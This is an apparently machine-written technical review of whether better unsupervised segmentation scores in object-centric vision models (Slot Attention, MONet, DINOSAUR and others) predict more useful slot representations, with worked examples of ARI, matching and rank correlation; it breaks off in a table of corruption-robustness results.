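# Does Better Unsupervised Segmentation Mean More Useful Object Representations?

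## Slots, masks and two ways to score an object representation

Object-centric learning trains a machine-learning model, without human labels, to represent an image as a set of vectors called slots, ideally one for each object in the scene. Given a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, a good object-centric model would put the cube's colour, shape, size and position in one slot and the ball's in another. A second program that counts the cubes or moves one could then use the slots instead of the pixels.

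Most of these models also produce masks. A mask is the set of pixels, or of larger square patches, that the model assigns to one slot. Masks are easy to score if a dataset includes the true outline of every object, because a short program can compare the two. A slot is harder to judge because it is only a list of unlabelled numbers, so the field has mostly ranked its models by their masks. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) compared its unsupervised model with two older ones in this way. On Multi-dSprites, a dataset of flat coloured shapes, it scored 91.3 out of 100, against 90.4 for MONet and 76.7 for IODINE. *Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) still describes mask benchmarks as the field's main test. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) says the same, and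 calls that test a poor proxy for what people want from the slots.

People want object representations to be useful. Usefulness here means how well a second model, of stated size and training, performs a stated task from the slots. Whether better masks make the slots more useful is an empirical question. The answer also bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners converge on the same high-level concepts.

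### How a slot model works

*QASA* (2026) and most other recent work treat Slot Attention, the method of Locatello and colleagues, as the mainstream approach. An encoder, which is a neural network, first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location. The model then draws a fixed number of slots at random from a single learned distribution, so the slots initially differ only by chance and none belongs to a particular region or kind of object.

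The slots now go through a few rounds of revision (three in the original experiments). In each round the model computes a match score $M_{ij}$ between the feature at location $i$ and slot $j$, using learned projections of both, and converts the scores into weights with a softmax:

$$\text{attn}_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}$$

The main difference from ordinary attention is that the sum in the denominator runs over slots rather than inputs, so the weights at each location add up to one across the slots. If three slots have match scores of 2, 0 and 0 at some location, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and any increase in the first slot's weight reduces the combined weight of the other two. Locatello and colleagues call this competition between slots.

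Each slot then takes the weighted average of the features assigned to it, and a small recurrent network combines that average with the slot's previous value. All slots share the same network, so any slot can hold any object. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, with slots as the cluster centres, except that the model learns the similarity measure and the update rule.

In the original version of the model, a decoder copies each slot onto every cell of a grid, adds position information, and computes a full-sized picture for each slot, with three channels for colour and one for a raw mask value. A second softmax over the slots turns the raw mask values at each pixel into shares that add up to one, and these shares are the masks. The model adds the colour pictures together in those proportions, and training reduces the squared difference between the result and the original image. To score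 the masks, an evaluator usually gives each pixel to the slot with the largest share.

This training objective has no term for objects. The slots are a bottleneck, and on simple scenes the most efficient way to encode an image through it is often to give each object its own slot. How reliably this happens depends on the number of slots, which the researcher chooses. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, trained and tested 225 configurations of Slot Attention on CLEVR, a dataset of rendered cubes, balls and cylinders. Models trained with far too many slots cut objects into pieces, while those trained with far too few merged some objects and split others. Correcting the number of slots after training did not fix these errors.

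Several other models recur in the studies of usefulness. *MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) uses a recurrent network that produces masks one at a time, each taken from the part of the image that earlier masks left over. A single variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds it, then encodes each masked region. *GENESIS* (Engelcke, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2019) also produces its masks in sequence, but it learns how each mask depends on the earlier ones and can therefore generate new scenes. IODINE starts from a rough guess at all the slots, then repeatedly decodes them, compares the result with the image and corrects them. *SPACE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) divides the image into a grid in which each cell can place a bounding box around at most one foreground object, and it models the background separately as a mixture of masked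 components.

Older models, such as the original Slot Attention, reconstruct pixels, which works poorly on photographs because a model can quickly cut its pixel error by matching colours without finding any objects. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2023) introduces DINOSAUR, which keeps Slot Attention but reconstructs the features of DINO, a vision network pretrained on a large image collection without labels. These features vary less within an object than colours do. SLATE compresses the image into a grid of discrete tokens, and a transformer decoder predicts those tokens one at a time from the slots. STEVE extends SLATE to video by adding a recurrent network that updates the slots from frame to frame.

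A transformer decoder has no mask channel, so the masks have to come from somewhere else. SLATE takes them from the attention weights inside Slot Attention. For the transformer version of DINOSAUR, Seitzer and colleagues tried both those weights and the decoder's own attention to the slots, and chose the decoder's because it gave better masks. The slots were the same either way. In MONet, too, one network makes the masks and another fills the slots. A segmentation score therefore measures the masks, which can change while the slot vectors that a later task would use stay the same.

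### Scoring the masks

The commonest segmentation score is the adjusted Rand index, or ARI. It treats the true objects and the predicted masks as two ways of sorting the same pixels into groups, and it counts pairs of pixels. Let $a_i$ be the number of pixels in true object $i$, $b_j$ the number in predicted mask $j$, $n_{ij}$ the number in both, and $n$ the total. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}$$

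where

$$S=\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2},\quad A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2},\quad B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2},\quad E=\frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

$S$ is the number of pixel pairs that both groupings put in the same group, and $E$ is the number expected by chance from groups of those sizes. Identical groupings score 1, random ones score 0 on average, and negative values are possible. The order of the masks does not affect the score. Most papers in this field report the foreground version, FG-ARI, which counts only pixels that belong to true objects.

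For example, suppose an image has six foreground pixels, three in each of two objects. They form 15 pairs, of which $A = 3 + 3 = 6$ lie within an object. If a model captures one object exactly but splits the other into masks of two pixels and one pixel, then $B = 3 + 1 + 0 = 4$, $S = 4$ and $E = 6 \times 4 / 15 = 1.6$, so the ARI is $(4 - 1.6)/(5 - 1.6)$, or about 0.71. If the model instead puts both objects in a single mask, then $B = 15$, $S = 6$ and $E = 6$, which makes the numerator and the ARI 0.

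The remaining scores are all based on intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers.

- Segmentation covering (SC) finds, for each true object, the predicted mask with the highest IoU, and averages those values with larger objects counting for more.
- Mean segmentation covering (mSC) is the same average with every object counting equally.
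- Mean intersection over union (mIoU) first pairs predicted masks with true ones and then averages the IoU of the pairs.
- Mean best overlap (mBO) assigns to each true mask the predicted mask that overlaps it most and averages the IoU, which makes it close to mSC. On photographs, researchers compute it either for individual objects or for whole classes, such as all the people in a picture at once.

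These scores can disagree sharply. The table extends the six-pixel example to five possible predictions.

| Predicted masks | FG-ARI | mSC |
|---|---|---|
| Both objects exactly right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One object split 2+1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Both objects merged in one mask | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Every pixel in its own mask | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Objects separated, but each mask also covers six background pixels | 1.00 | 0.33 |

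ARI penalises over-segmentation (cutting one object into several pieces), as the second and fourth rows show, although Engelcke and colleagues brought SC and mSC into this field on the grounds that it does not. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the weakness more accurately. ARI drops both when a model splits objects and when it merges them, and you can't tell from the score alone which has happened. They therefore propose reporting two more scores. Adjusted Rand precision measures how far pixels that share a mask also share an object, and adjusted Rand recall measures how far pixels that share an object also share a mask. For the 2+1 split, precision is 1 and recall is about 0.55, and their harmonic mean is the ARI of 0.71.

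The example behind Engelcke and colleagues' complaint does reveal a flaw in FG-ARI, though not the one they complained about. FG-ARI ignores background pixels, so a mask can spill over the background without lowering the score, as in the last row of the table. In their example, an image with four foreground objects, MONet scored a higher ARI than GENESIS (0.89 against 0.83) even though its masks merged objects with the background. Its SC was only 0.47, against 0.83 for GENESIS. *GENESIS-V2* (2021) notes that when an image has only one foreground object, a model that puts the entire image in one mask gets a perfect FG-ARI.

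Whether such a spill matters depends on the task. A robot that has to grasp an object needs to locate its edge, while a program that only has to name the object's colour may do well with a rough outline. "Better segmentation" is therefore an incomplete description unless we know which score improved.

### Scoring what the slots contain

To find out what a slot contains, researchers train a second model, called the downstream model, to perform a task using the slot as input. They usually freeze the object-centric model's parameters first, so that only the downstream model learns. Otherwise, training on the task could change the slots, and a good result would reflect the task's labels as much as the earlier unsupervised learning.

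The size of the downstream model matters a lot. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) predicted object properties using a linear model and small networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 256 units, each trained on 10,000 images. A linear model can succeed only if the slot encodes a property very directly, whereas a larger network can also recover information that is tangled together. For the same reason, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of 2, 5 and 15 layers in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*. With two layers, slots clearly beat a dense representation (one vector per image patch, with no grouping into objects) on some of their datasets, but the gap almost closed with five layers.

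Singh and colleagues use language models with roughly 3 and 7 billion parameters as downstream models. They point out that every such test, however small the downstream model, measures both what information the representation contains and how easily that model can extract it. A claim that one representation is more useful than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task, the downstream model and the amount of training.

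With a segmentation score and a usefulness score for each of several models, one can ask whether the two put the models in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the $n$ models on each score, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

This form holds when there are no ties. $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If the segmentation ranks of five models are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their usefulness ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8.

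A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models, and it depends heavily on which models are compared. Suppose three of six models failed to find objects at all and do badly on both scores, while the other three do well on both. Suppose also that within each trio, the order by usefulness is the reverse of the order by segmentation. The rank correlation over all six is still 0.54. The segmentation score would help a researcher discard failed training runs, but a researcher who used it to choose among the three good models would pick the least useful one. Interpreting correlations from different studies therefore requires knowing which models were compared, and in particular how many had failed outright.

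### Why good masks might bring useful slots

Dittadi and colleagues treat the two kinds of score as measures of separate requirements for an object-centric representation. The first, object embodiment, is that the representation contains information about where an object is and which part of the scene it occupies. For models that learn without labels, they tested this with masks. The second, informativeness, is that the representation contains what later tasks need, in whatever form. They tested this by predicting the properties that each dataset records for its objects, such as colour and shape. They observed that earlier researchers had mainly evaluated the first requirement, hoping the second would follow, and they tried to check whether it does.

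It is reasonable to hope that better masks mean more useful slots, because the decoder in a slot autoencoder must reconstruct the region under each mask from the corresponding slot alone. If the mask covers exactly one object, the slot must contain enough information about that object's colour, outline and position for the decoder to redraw it. If the mask covers two objects, one vector has to describe both, and a downstream model that reads "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" from it must still work out which colour belongs to which shape. If an object is split between two slots, there may be no single slot that contains its whole shape.

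Burgess and colleagues supplied some direct evidence while designing MONet. They trained the part of the model that encodes and rebuilds regions, using masks they provided, on rendered images of a room with up to three objects. One version received the true masks for the floor, sky, walls and objects, another received a single mask over the whole image, and a third received the true masks of a different, random image. The true masks gave by far the lowest reconstruction error, and the mismatched masks did worse than even the single mask. Burgess and colleagues' explanation is that a network that handles one object at a time can reuse the same computations for each, and so gets more from a fixed number of parameters.

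That experiment measured how well the model could reconstruct the image, which is only an indirect measure of how useful its slots are. Squared pixel error gives most weight to whatever covers many pixels. A small detail that decides the answer to a question may add almost nothing to the error, and a slot can lose it while the mask stays correct. The decoder is also a large network trained together with the slots, so it can learn to extract information from them that a linear model, or a reinforcement learning agent with little experience, cannot. Models such as DINOSAUR reconstruct another network's features instead of the image, so training doesn't push their slots to keep anything those features leave out.

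## Predicting object properties from frozen slots

The most direct way to find out what a slot contains is to predict an object's colour, shape, size or position from it, a task called property prediction. The task is relatively easy, but performance on it seems to indicate how well a representation will work for harder ones. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that models whose slots allow accurate property prediction also tend to do well at answering questions about images. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, found a similar pattern for representations without slots, in experiments with a robot finger and a single cube. Encoders that gave accurate property predictions on unfamiliar images also tended to produce robot controllers that worked well in unfamiliar scenes.

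Dittadi and colleagues (2022) provide the standard evidence that better masks come with slots from which object properties can be predicted more accurately. They compared several segmentation scores with property prediction across a large set of trained models.

### The design of the 2022 study

Dittadi and colleagues trained four object-centric models, MONet, GENESIS, Slot Attention and SPACE, on five datasets of synthetic images. They trained each model on each dataset with ten random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. This produced 200 trained models. For comparison, they trained 50 variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress the whole image into a single vector without dividing it into objects. They used two kinds of VAE with different decoders, and trained each kind with five seeds per dataset. Training and evaluating all 250 models took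 the equivalent of about 1.44 years on one graphics processor.

| Dataset | Scenes | Labelled properties |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 3 to 6 rendered cubes, balls and cylinders | colour, material, shape, size, position |
| Multi-dSprites | 2 to 5 flat shapes on grey, sometimes overlapping | colour, shape, scale, position |
| Shapestacks | towers of 2 to 6 blocks | colour, shape |
| Tetrominoes | 3 Tetris pieces on black | colour, shape (19 kinds), position |
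| Objects Room | 1 to 3 objects in a room | none |

Objects Room has true masks but no property labels, so the comparison between segmentation and usefulness uses only the other four datasets, with 40 object-centric models on each.

Nobody had previously run any of the four architectures on all five datasets, and the inventors of SPACE had used none of the five. Dittadi and colleagues therefore re-implemented or adapted the models and searched for workable settings where the published ones did badly. For SPACE, they tried 100 configurations per dataset. This tuning matters for interpreting the results, because an architecture poorly suited to a dataset may produce both poor masks and poor slots.

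They then froze every model and trained the downstream models, which ranged from linear models to networks with three hidden layers, on 10,000 images. They used another 1,000 images to decide when to stop training and 2,000 more for testing. The downstream model reads one slot at a time, using the same weights for every slot, and predicts all the properties of one object at once. The score is accuracy for categories such as shape and $R^2$ for numbers such as position. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so perfect predictions score 1 and always guessing the average scores 0.

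### Pairing slots with objects

Slots come in no particular order. If the downstream model reads "red cube" from slot 2, somebody still has to decide which object in the scene that answer is about before marking it right or wrong. The usual solution is to compute a cost for every possible pair of object and slot, and then to choose the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. With $L_{mk}$ as the cost of pairing object $m$ with slot $k$, and with at least as many slots as objects, the task is to find the assignment $\pi$ that minimises

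$$\sum_{m} L_{m,\pi(m)}$$

where no two objects may share a slot. The Hungarian algorithm, a method from the 1950s, finds the best assignment without trying them all. This is a real saving. Six objects and seven slots allow 5,040 pairings, but SPACE has 69 slots on most of these datasets, which allows about 86 billion.

Suppose a scene has two objects and a model has three slots, with these costs:

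| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Blue ball | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The smallest entry pairs the red cube with slot 1. The ball's best remaining match is then slot 2, for a total of 1.8. The Hungarian algorithm instead gives the cube slot 2 and the ball slot 1, for a total of 0.7. Slot 3, which might hold the background, stays unpaired and doesn't affect the score.

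Dittadi and colleagues used two kinds of cost. In loss matching, the cost is the downstream model's prediction error if slot $k$'s answer were about object $m$. In mask matching, the cost is the negative cosine similarity between the slot's mask and the object's true mask, so it is lower when the masks overlap better, and it doesn't depend on the slot's content.

The two methods can choose different pairings. Suppose the table above lists prediction errors, and the model's masks are so fragmented that each covers parts of both objects. Pairing the cube with slot 1 and the ball with slot 2 might then give a total mask similarity of 0.86, against 0.82 for the reverse. Mask matching would choose the first pairing and record a total error of 1.8, even though the reverse pairing has an error of only 0.7.

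A VAE has no slots to pair with objects, so its downstream model takes the whole vector, predicts the properties of all the objects together, and splits the output into one piece per object. Loss matching can then pair the pieces with the objects. Alternatively, the researcher puts the true objects in a fixed order based on their properties and expects the predictions in that order.

### What the predictions showed

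In most cases a small downstream network could predict the properties accurately from the slots, and larger ones usually helped only a little. Shape on Tetrominoes was an exception. A linear model predicted it perfectly from Slot Attention's slots, but predictions from the other three architectures' slots kept improving as the downstream network grew, because those slots encoded shape in a form that was harder to extract.

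Dittadi and colleagues' main finding was a strong positive rank correlation between a model's foreground ARI and how well its slots predicted object properties, which held for every property on all four labelled datasets. Segmentation covering and its unweighted mean showed no consistent trend across datasets. Lower reconstruction error also correlated significantly with better property prediction on every dataset, but usually less strongly than ARI did. They recommended selecting models by ARI when true masks are available. For simple images like these, they suggested reconstruction error as a fallback because it needs no labels.

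ARI tracked usefulness best, and like the property prediction task, it ignores how the background is segmented. On CLEVR, Multi-dSprites and Tetrominoes, Slot Attention had a high ARI but much lower covering scores, because it tended to spread the background over many slots. This lowers the covering scores but not foreground ARI, and it doesn't matter for property prediction because the downstream model doesn't have to predict anything about the background.

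The VAEs generally did worse than the object-centric models, though not always by much. They did fairly well on colour and size in CLEVR and on colour in Tetrominoes. In the clearest cases, shape in Tetrominoes and colour in Shapestacks, a linear model did no better than guessing, but a network with one or two hidden layers reached fairly high accuracy. The VAE vector therefore contained the information, in a form that a linear model could not use. In many other cases, even the largest downstream network gained little.

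Comparing VAEs with slot models is less straightforward than comparing slot models with one another. The VAE's downstream model has a harder task because it must describe every object at once, but it also benefits more from guessing. A model that ignores the image and always predicts one object on the left, one in the middle and one on the right will get positions roughly right once the matching has paired its predictions with the objects. Dittadi and colleagues therefore compared the VAEs with the best score that a constant prediction could achieve. Several VAE results that seemed good, including positions on three datasets, look less impressive against this baseline. They concluded that the two kinds of representation are hard to compare on this task, and that the properties seem to be present in VAEs but less explicit and harder to use.

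They also listed limitations of the study. All the images are synthetic, and the properties are independent both within and between objects, so a cube's colour gives no hint of its size or of what stands next to it. In photographs such hints are everywhere. All four object-centric models are autoencoders that treat the image as a mixture of components. The re-implementations and settings were a best effort, and property prediction was the only downstream task. (They also tested the models on altered scenes, with a limited choice of alterations.)

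### Textured objects

On plain-coloured objects, the 2022 models that reconstructed the image more accurately also tended to have a higher ARI, so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered for the slots. Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022), in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, separated the two by giving the objects detailed surface patterns. They used neural style transfer to repaint CLEVR and Multi-dSprites scenes in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They then restored the original plain backgrounds, so only the objects had texture and the true masks and labels still applied.

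Papa and colleagues trained MONet and Slot Attention on these images. MONet reconstructed the images well but grouped pixels by colour, so one slot would collect the yellow patches of several objects and another the dark blue patches. They call this hyper-segmentation, to distinguish it from ordinary over-segmentation, in which no slot holds parts of several objects. Slot Attention blurred away the textures and kept most objects whole, but still split some. With its original settings, it had a much better ARI than MONet but a considerably worse reconstruction error.

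Papa and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. MONet produces its masks and slots with separate networks, so the mask network can lower the reconstruction error by picking out pixels of the same colour, and the slot only has to store that colour. In Slot Attention, each slot must generate both the shape and the appearance of its region. Papa and colleagues also tried to improve both models. They trained 18 configurations of MONet on both datasets, which made its reconstructions blurrier and raised its ARI somewhat, but it still hyper-segmented. A much deeper encoder and decoder improved Slot Attention on both measures.

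They then predicted object properties from the slots, leaving out properties that the new textures had altered. MONet did worse than Slot Attention throughout, before and after the repairs. Over all the models trained on each dataset, higher ARI correlated strongly with better prediction of every property. Reconstruction error correlated much more weakly with prediction, and hardly at all in their scatter plots. This makes sense for the properties they tested, because a slot can record where a heart-shaped object is and how large it is without recording its brushstrokes, which cause most of the pixel error. If the task had been to identify the texture, a blurry model would presumably have lost its advantage.

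The experiment therefore rules out one explanation of the earlier result, that ARI predicts useful slots only because models with good masks also reconstruct the image well. It also weakens the case for using reconstruction error to choose models without labels.

### Does the correlation hold within one architecture?

Both studies computed their correlations over all architectures and seeds together, which leaves a serious gap in the argument. If ARI correlates strongly with usefulness, researchers will probably want to use it to choose among training runs or settings of one model, or to judge whether a change to that model has improved its slots. A pooled correlation can be high even if ARI helps with neither.

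Differences between architectures alone can produce a high rank correlation between ARI and property prediction. Each dataset of the main study has four architectures with ten seeds each. If the architectures ranked in the same order on both scores, with no overlap between their seeds, and the scores were unrelated within each architecture, the rank correlation over all 40 models would be about 0.94. It would still be 0.88 if the two scores ranked each architecture's seeds in opposite orders. With only two architectures, as in the study of textures, the corresponding figures would be about 0.75 and 0.5.

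These cases are invented, and the real scores surely overlap more, but they show that a strong pooled correlation can occur even when there is no relation among models of the same architecture. A significance test over 40 models treats them as independent observations, but the ten models of each architecture have a lot in common, and a comparison between architectures has only four data points. Four architectures can be ordered in 24 ways, so even perfect agreement between two orderings would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

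The correlation appeared on four datasets, so it is unlikely to be luck. A common cause is harder to rule out. An architecture with more capacity, or with settings that suit the dataset better, could produce both better masks and better slots even if mask quality had no effect on slot quality.

Pooling also complicates the contrast between ARI and segmentation covering. If the best of the same four architectures dropped to last place on segmentation covering, only because it spreads the background over many slots, the pooled correlation between covering and usefulness would fall from 0.94 to about −0.19. Slot Attention tends to spread the background in this way, so much of the inconsistency in the covering scores might come from that one architecture.

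Papa and colleagues provide mixed evidence about what happens within a single architecture. When they coloured the points in their scatter plots by model, MONet and Slot Attention formed clearly distinct patterns, so a single trend line describes neither very well. MONet's hyper-segmentation is also an outright failure to find objects, so their correlation largely compares a model that failed with one that mostly succeeded. They noticed that removing some of the direct connections in MONet's mask network raised ARI slightly, but the slots were reconstructing bigger patches of objects without separating the objects correctly, which shows that a small gain in ARI can come from something other than better separation.

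The cleanest relevant test within one architecture measured planning rather than property prediction. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) saved copies of one object-centric video model, SlotContrast, at different stages of training. On top of each copy they trained a world model, a network that predicts how the slots will change after an action, and used it to plan how to push a T-shaped block to a target. The planner and the design of the world model were the same for every copy. The success rate rose almost linearly with FG-ARI (Pearson correlation of 0.96) and with mBO (0.94).

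Differences between architectures can't explain this result, but training time might, because a later copy of the model has had longer to improve in every respect, including ones that masks don't reveal. The gains also flattened out once the slots were good, and did so early on a second task, with a cube in three dimensions. So the correlation mainly reflects the difference between slots that have captured the objects and slots that haven't yet. Someone choosing between two finished models would probably gain little by picking the one with better segmentation.

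### How the test itself rewards good masks

Some of the agreement between segmentation and property prediction comes from how researchers score property prediction. Mask matching is the clearest example. Dittadi and colleagues found that correlations with ARI tended to be stronger under mask matching than under loss matching, which they called perhaps unsurprising. If the masks are poor, the matching will pair some slots with the wrong objects, and the downstream model will score poorly on slots that may be informative. It will also train on wrong labels, since the same matching supplies its training targets.

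Papa and colleagues found that both versions of MONet scored significantly higher with loss matching than with mask matching, especially on numerical properties such as position. Slot Attention, whose masks were more accurate, scored about the same either way. Part of MONet's deficit under mask matching therefore came from faulty pairing of slots with objects. Under mask matching, segmentation quality affects both the segmentation score and the property prediction score, so a correlation between the two partly reflects the matching method.

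The main results of both studies use loss matching, so they don't depend on this. Loss matching is biased in the other direction, because it always chooses the pairing that gives the model the best score. A model with many spare slots has more chances of a good match by luck, which could favour SPACE, with its 69 slots, over a model with seven.

A second problem remains under either kind of matching. The downstream model receives one slot at a time and can give only one answer per slot. If a model puts a red cube and a blue ball into the same slot, that slot might contain a complete description of both, but the downstream model can report only one of them. The other object is then matched to a slot that holds something else. Merging objects therefore lowers the prediction score even when no information has been lost, and it also lowers ARI. Splitting an object has the same effect, though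 less severely, because the downstream model never receives the pieces together.

Predicting properties from single slots is in this sense partly a second measure of separation. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the slots will be used. If a program handles objects one at a time, for example by picking a slot and reading off the object's colour, separation is part of what makes the slots useful, and the test is fair. A transformer that reads all the slots together can combine information across them, so the test probably overstates how much clean masks matter for it. Giving the downstream model all the slots at once, as Dittadi and colleagues did with the VAE vectors, would test this.

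### Photographs and newer models

Both 2022 studies tested models that reconstruct the pixels of synthetic scenes, and the field has since moved on to photographs and pretrained features. The practice of ranking models by their masks has changed less, as *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) observes. Published results on property prediction are hard to compare because, according to *QASA*, many papers leave the task out or include only one competitor, and those that include it use different pretrained networks and metrics. *QASA* tests several recent slot models, including DINOSAUR, under one protocol on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A linear or one-hidden-layer model predicts each object's category and centre coordinates from frozen slots.

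The most revealing recent results come from Dey and colleagues, who also predicted category and position on photographs. They compared two models. DINOSAURv2 is DINOSAUR built on the features of DINOv2, a newer version of the pretrained network DINO. FT-DINO, which Singh and colleagues call FT-DINOSAUR and describe as a leading model for object discovery, also adjusts the pretrained network during training. For each model, Dey and colleagues tested the slots and, as an alternative, a "patch average", which is the mean of the DINOv2 features in the region under each slot's mask. Category accuracy in the table is the share of objects for which the downstream model's first guess was right.

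| Model and number of slots | Vector tested | Category accuracy (%) | Horizontal position ($R^2$) | Vertical position ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2, 7 | slot | 62.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| DINOSAURv2, 7 | patch average | 62.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| FT-DINO, 7 | slot | 49.1 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| FT-DINO, 7 | patch average | 61.2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| FT-DINO, 64 | slot | 66.4 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| FT-DINO, 64 | patch average | 74.6 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
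| FT-DINO, 144 | slot | 68.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| FT-DINO, 144 | patch average | 77.7 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With seven slots each, the stronger segmenter's slots are less useful, predicting category almost 14 percentage points less accurately. FT-DINO's slots and patch averages use the same masks, so their segmentation scores are identical, but their accuracy differs by 12 points. The two models' patch averages use the same features under different masks, and their accuracy differs by less than 2 points. For this pair of models, accuracy depends far more on what a slot stores about its region than on which region it covers.

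The results with 64 and 144 slots support the same conclusion, though less strongly. COCO images contain fewer than ten objects on average, so with 144 slots most objects must be split across several slots unless many slots stay empty. ARI penalises this splitting, yet category accuracy rose by about 20 points between 7 and 144 slots. Some of that gain may come from small objects finally getting their own slots, which is a real improvement in segmentation, and some may come from having more slots to match with each object.

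These results are compatible with the 2022 correlations. The older studies covered models whose masks ranged from badly wrong to nearly perfect, and across that range, slots that mix up several objects are an obvious handicap. DINOSAURv2 and FT-DINO both find objects reasonably well, and their masks differ much less than the information their slots retain. This one pair is enough to show that the model with better masks can have worse slots. Finding out how often that happens would take a larger comparison, with many seeds of each modern architecture and a separate correlation for each architecture.

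## Changed scenes and unseen combinations of properties

The property-prediction results so far come from test images of the same kind as the training images. People who build object-centric models usually hope the representations will also work on unfamiliar images. If each object has its own slot, a strange object should disturb only one slot, and a familiar shape in an unfamiliar colour should still be easy to describe. Researchers test this with a distribution shift, a systematic difference between training images and test images. A good segmentation score on the new images is still a guide to usefulness if the masks and slot contents both stay accurate, but it is misleading if only the masks do.

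### Six ways to change a scene

In their 2022 study, Dittadi and colleagues changed the test images in six ways. Three of the changes affect a single object and three affect the whole scene. They had trained the object-centric models only on the original images.

| Change | What the researchers did | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| New colour | randomly shifted one object's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | all but Multi-dSprites |
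| New texture | repainted one object in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* | all |
| New shape | added a triangle to scenes with at most four objects | Multi-dSprites |
| Occlusion | covered part of the scene with a grey square, 40% of the image's height and width | all |
| Cropping | cut out the central two-thirds of the image in each direction and enlarged it to full size | all |
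| More objects | showed up to 10 objects, where training scenes had at most 6 | CLEVR |

They then scored the masks and gave the slots to downstream models trained on the original images. When an object had a new colour or texture, they did not test colour or material, and for the triangle they did not test shape, because the downstream model had no right answer to choose from. They tested only the odd object's familiar properties. A recoloured cube still has a shape, size and position, and any loss of accuracy on those properties is a side effect of the new colour.

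### One odd object

A new colour or shape usually changed ARI little, except for Slot Attention on Tetrominoes. A new texture lowered ARI moderately in some cases. Reconstruction error often rose sharply for objects with a new colour or texture while ARI barely changed, so the models could still segment objects they could no longer reconstruct accurately.

The downstream model predicted the properties of the unchanged objects about as well as before, but it often did significantly worse on the odd object, even though it was predicting only familiar properties. Giving each object its own slot is supposed to keep problems with one object from affecting the others, and here it did, which would help a program that handles objects one at a time. However, the odd object's slot became much less useful even though the segmentation score stayed fairly stable.

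How much segmentation and property prediction diverged is harder to judge, because the mask scores cover the whole scene while the property scores treat the odd object separately. Suppose a scene has six objects of 100 pixels each. If a model separates five of them perfectly but cuts the odd one into equal halves, ARI is still 0.95. If it instead puts the odd object into the same mask as one of its neighbours, ARI is 0.82. Either score would look like a mild or moderate drop, even though the model failed to segment the one object that changed. Some of the odd objects whose properties could not be read may therefore have had bad masks as well. Finding out how many would require a score for the odd object's mask alone.

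Good reconstructions cannot replace such a score. MONet reconstructed changed scenes relatively well, but Dittadi and colleagues suspect that it did so by grouping pixels mostly by colour, as on the textured images. Grouping by colour does not necessarily separate the objects.

### Changes to the whole scene

Occlusion lowered ARI only slightly, as did adding objects to CLEVR scenes, but cropping often damaged the masks badly. All three changes generally made property prediction worse, by about as much as a single odd object did. Cropping therefore harmed both segmentation and property prediction, while occlusion and extra objects harmed property prediction more than segmentation.

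The crowded scenes also show that a stable ARI can be misleading. Slot Attention's score did not fall much, but its reconstructions showed that it could not always handle the additional objects, even with extra slots. SPACE handled them remarkably well. The VAEs, which have no slots, often drew the right number of objects but got some sizes, colours or shapes wrong. Dittadi and colleagues found this surprising because nothing in a VAE's design helps it handle more objects.

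Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, studied a different kind of global change, image corruption caused by cameras and weather. They trained six models on clean CLEVR images. SPACE, SPAIR and GNM describe objects through local windows, while IODINE, GENESIS-V2 and EfficientMORL divide up the pixels directly. The test set contained 10,000 new scenes, each rendered with several kinds of corruption. The table gives mIoU out of 100 for some of these corruptions, from each model's best of three training runs.

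| Model | Clean | Noise | Clouds | Altered brightness curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAIR | 73.0 | 72.1 | 57.9 | 25.2 |
| IODINE | 66.2 | 67.1 | 39.5 | 22.8 |
| GNM | 61.0 | 58.0 | 35.4 | 45.5 |
| SPACE | 51.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| GENESIS-V2 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 38.4 | 26.0 |
| EfficientMORL | 20.7 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 15.5 |

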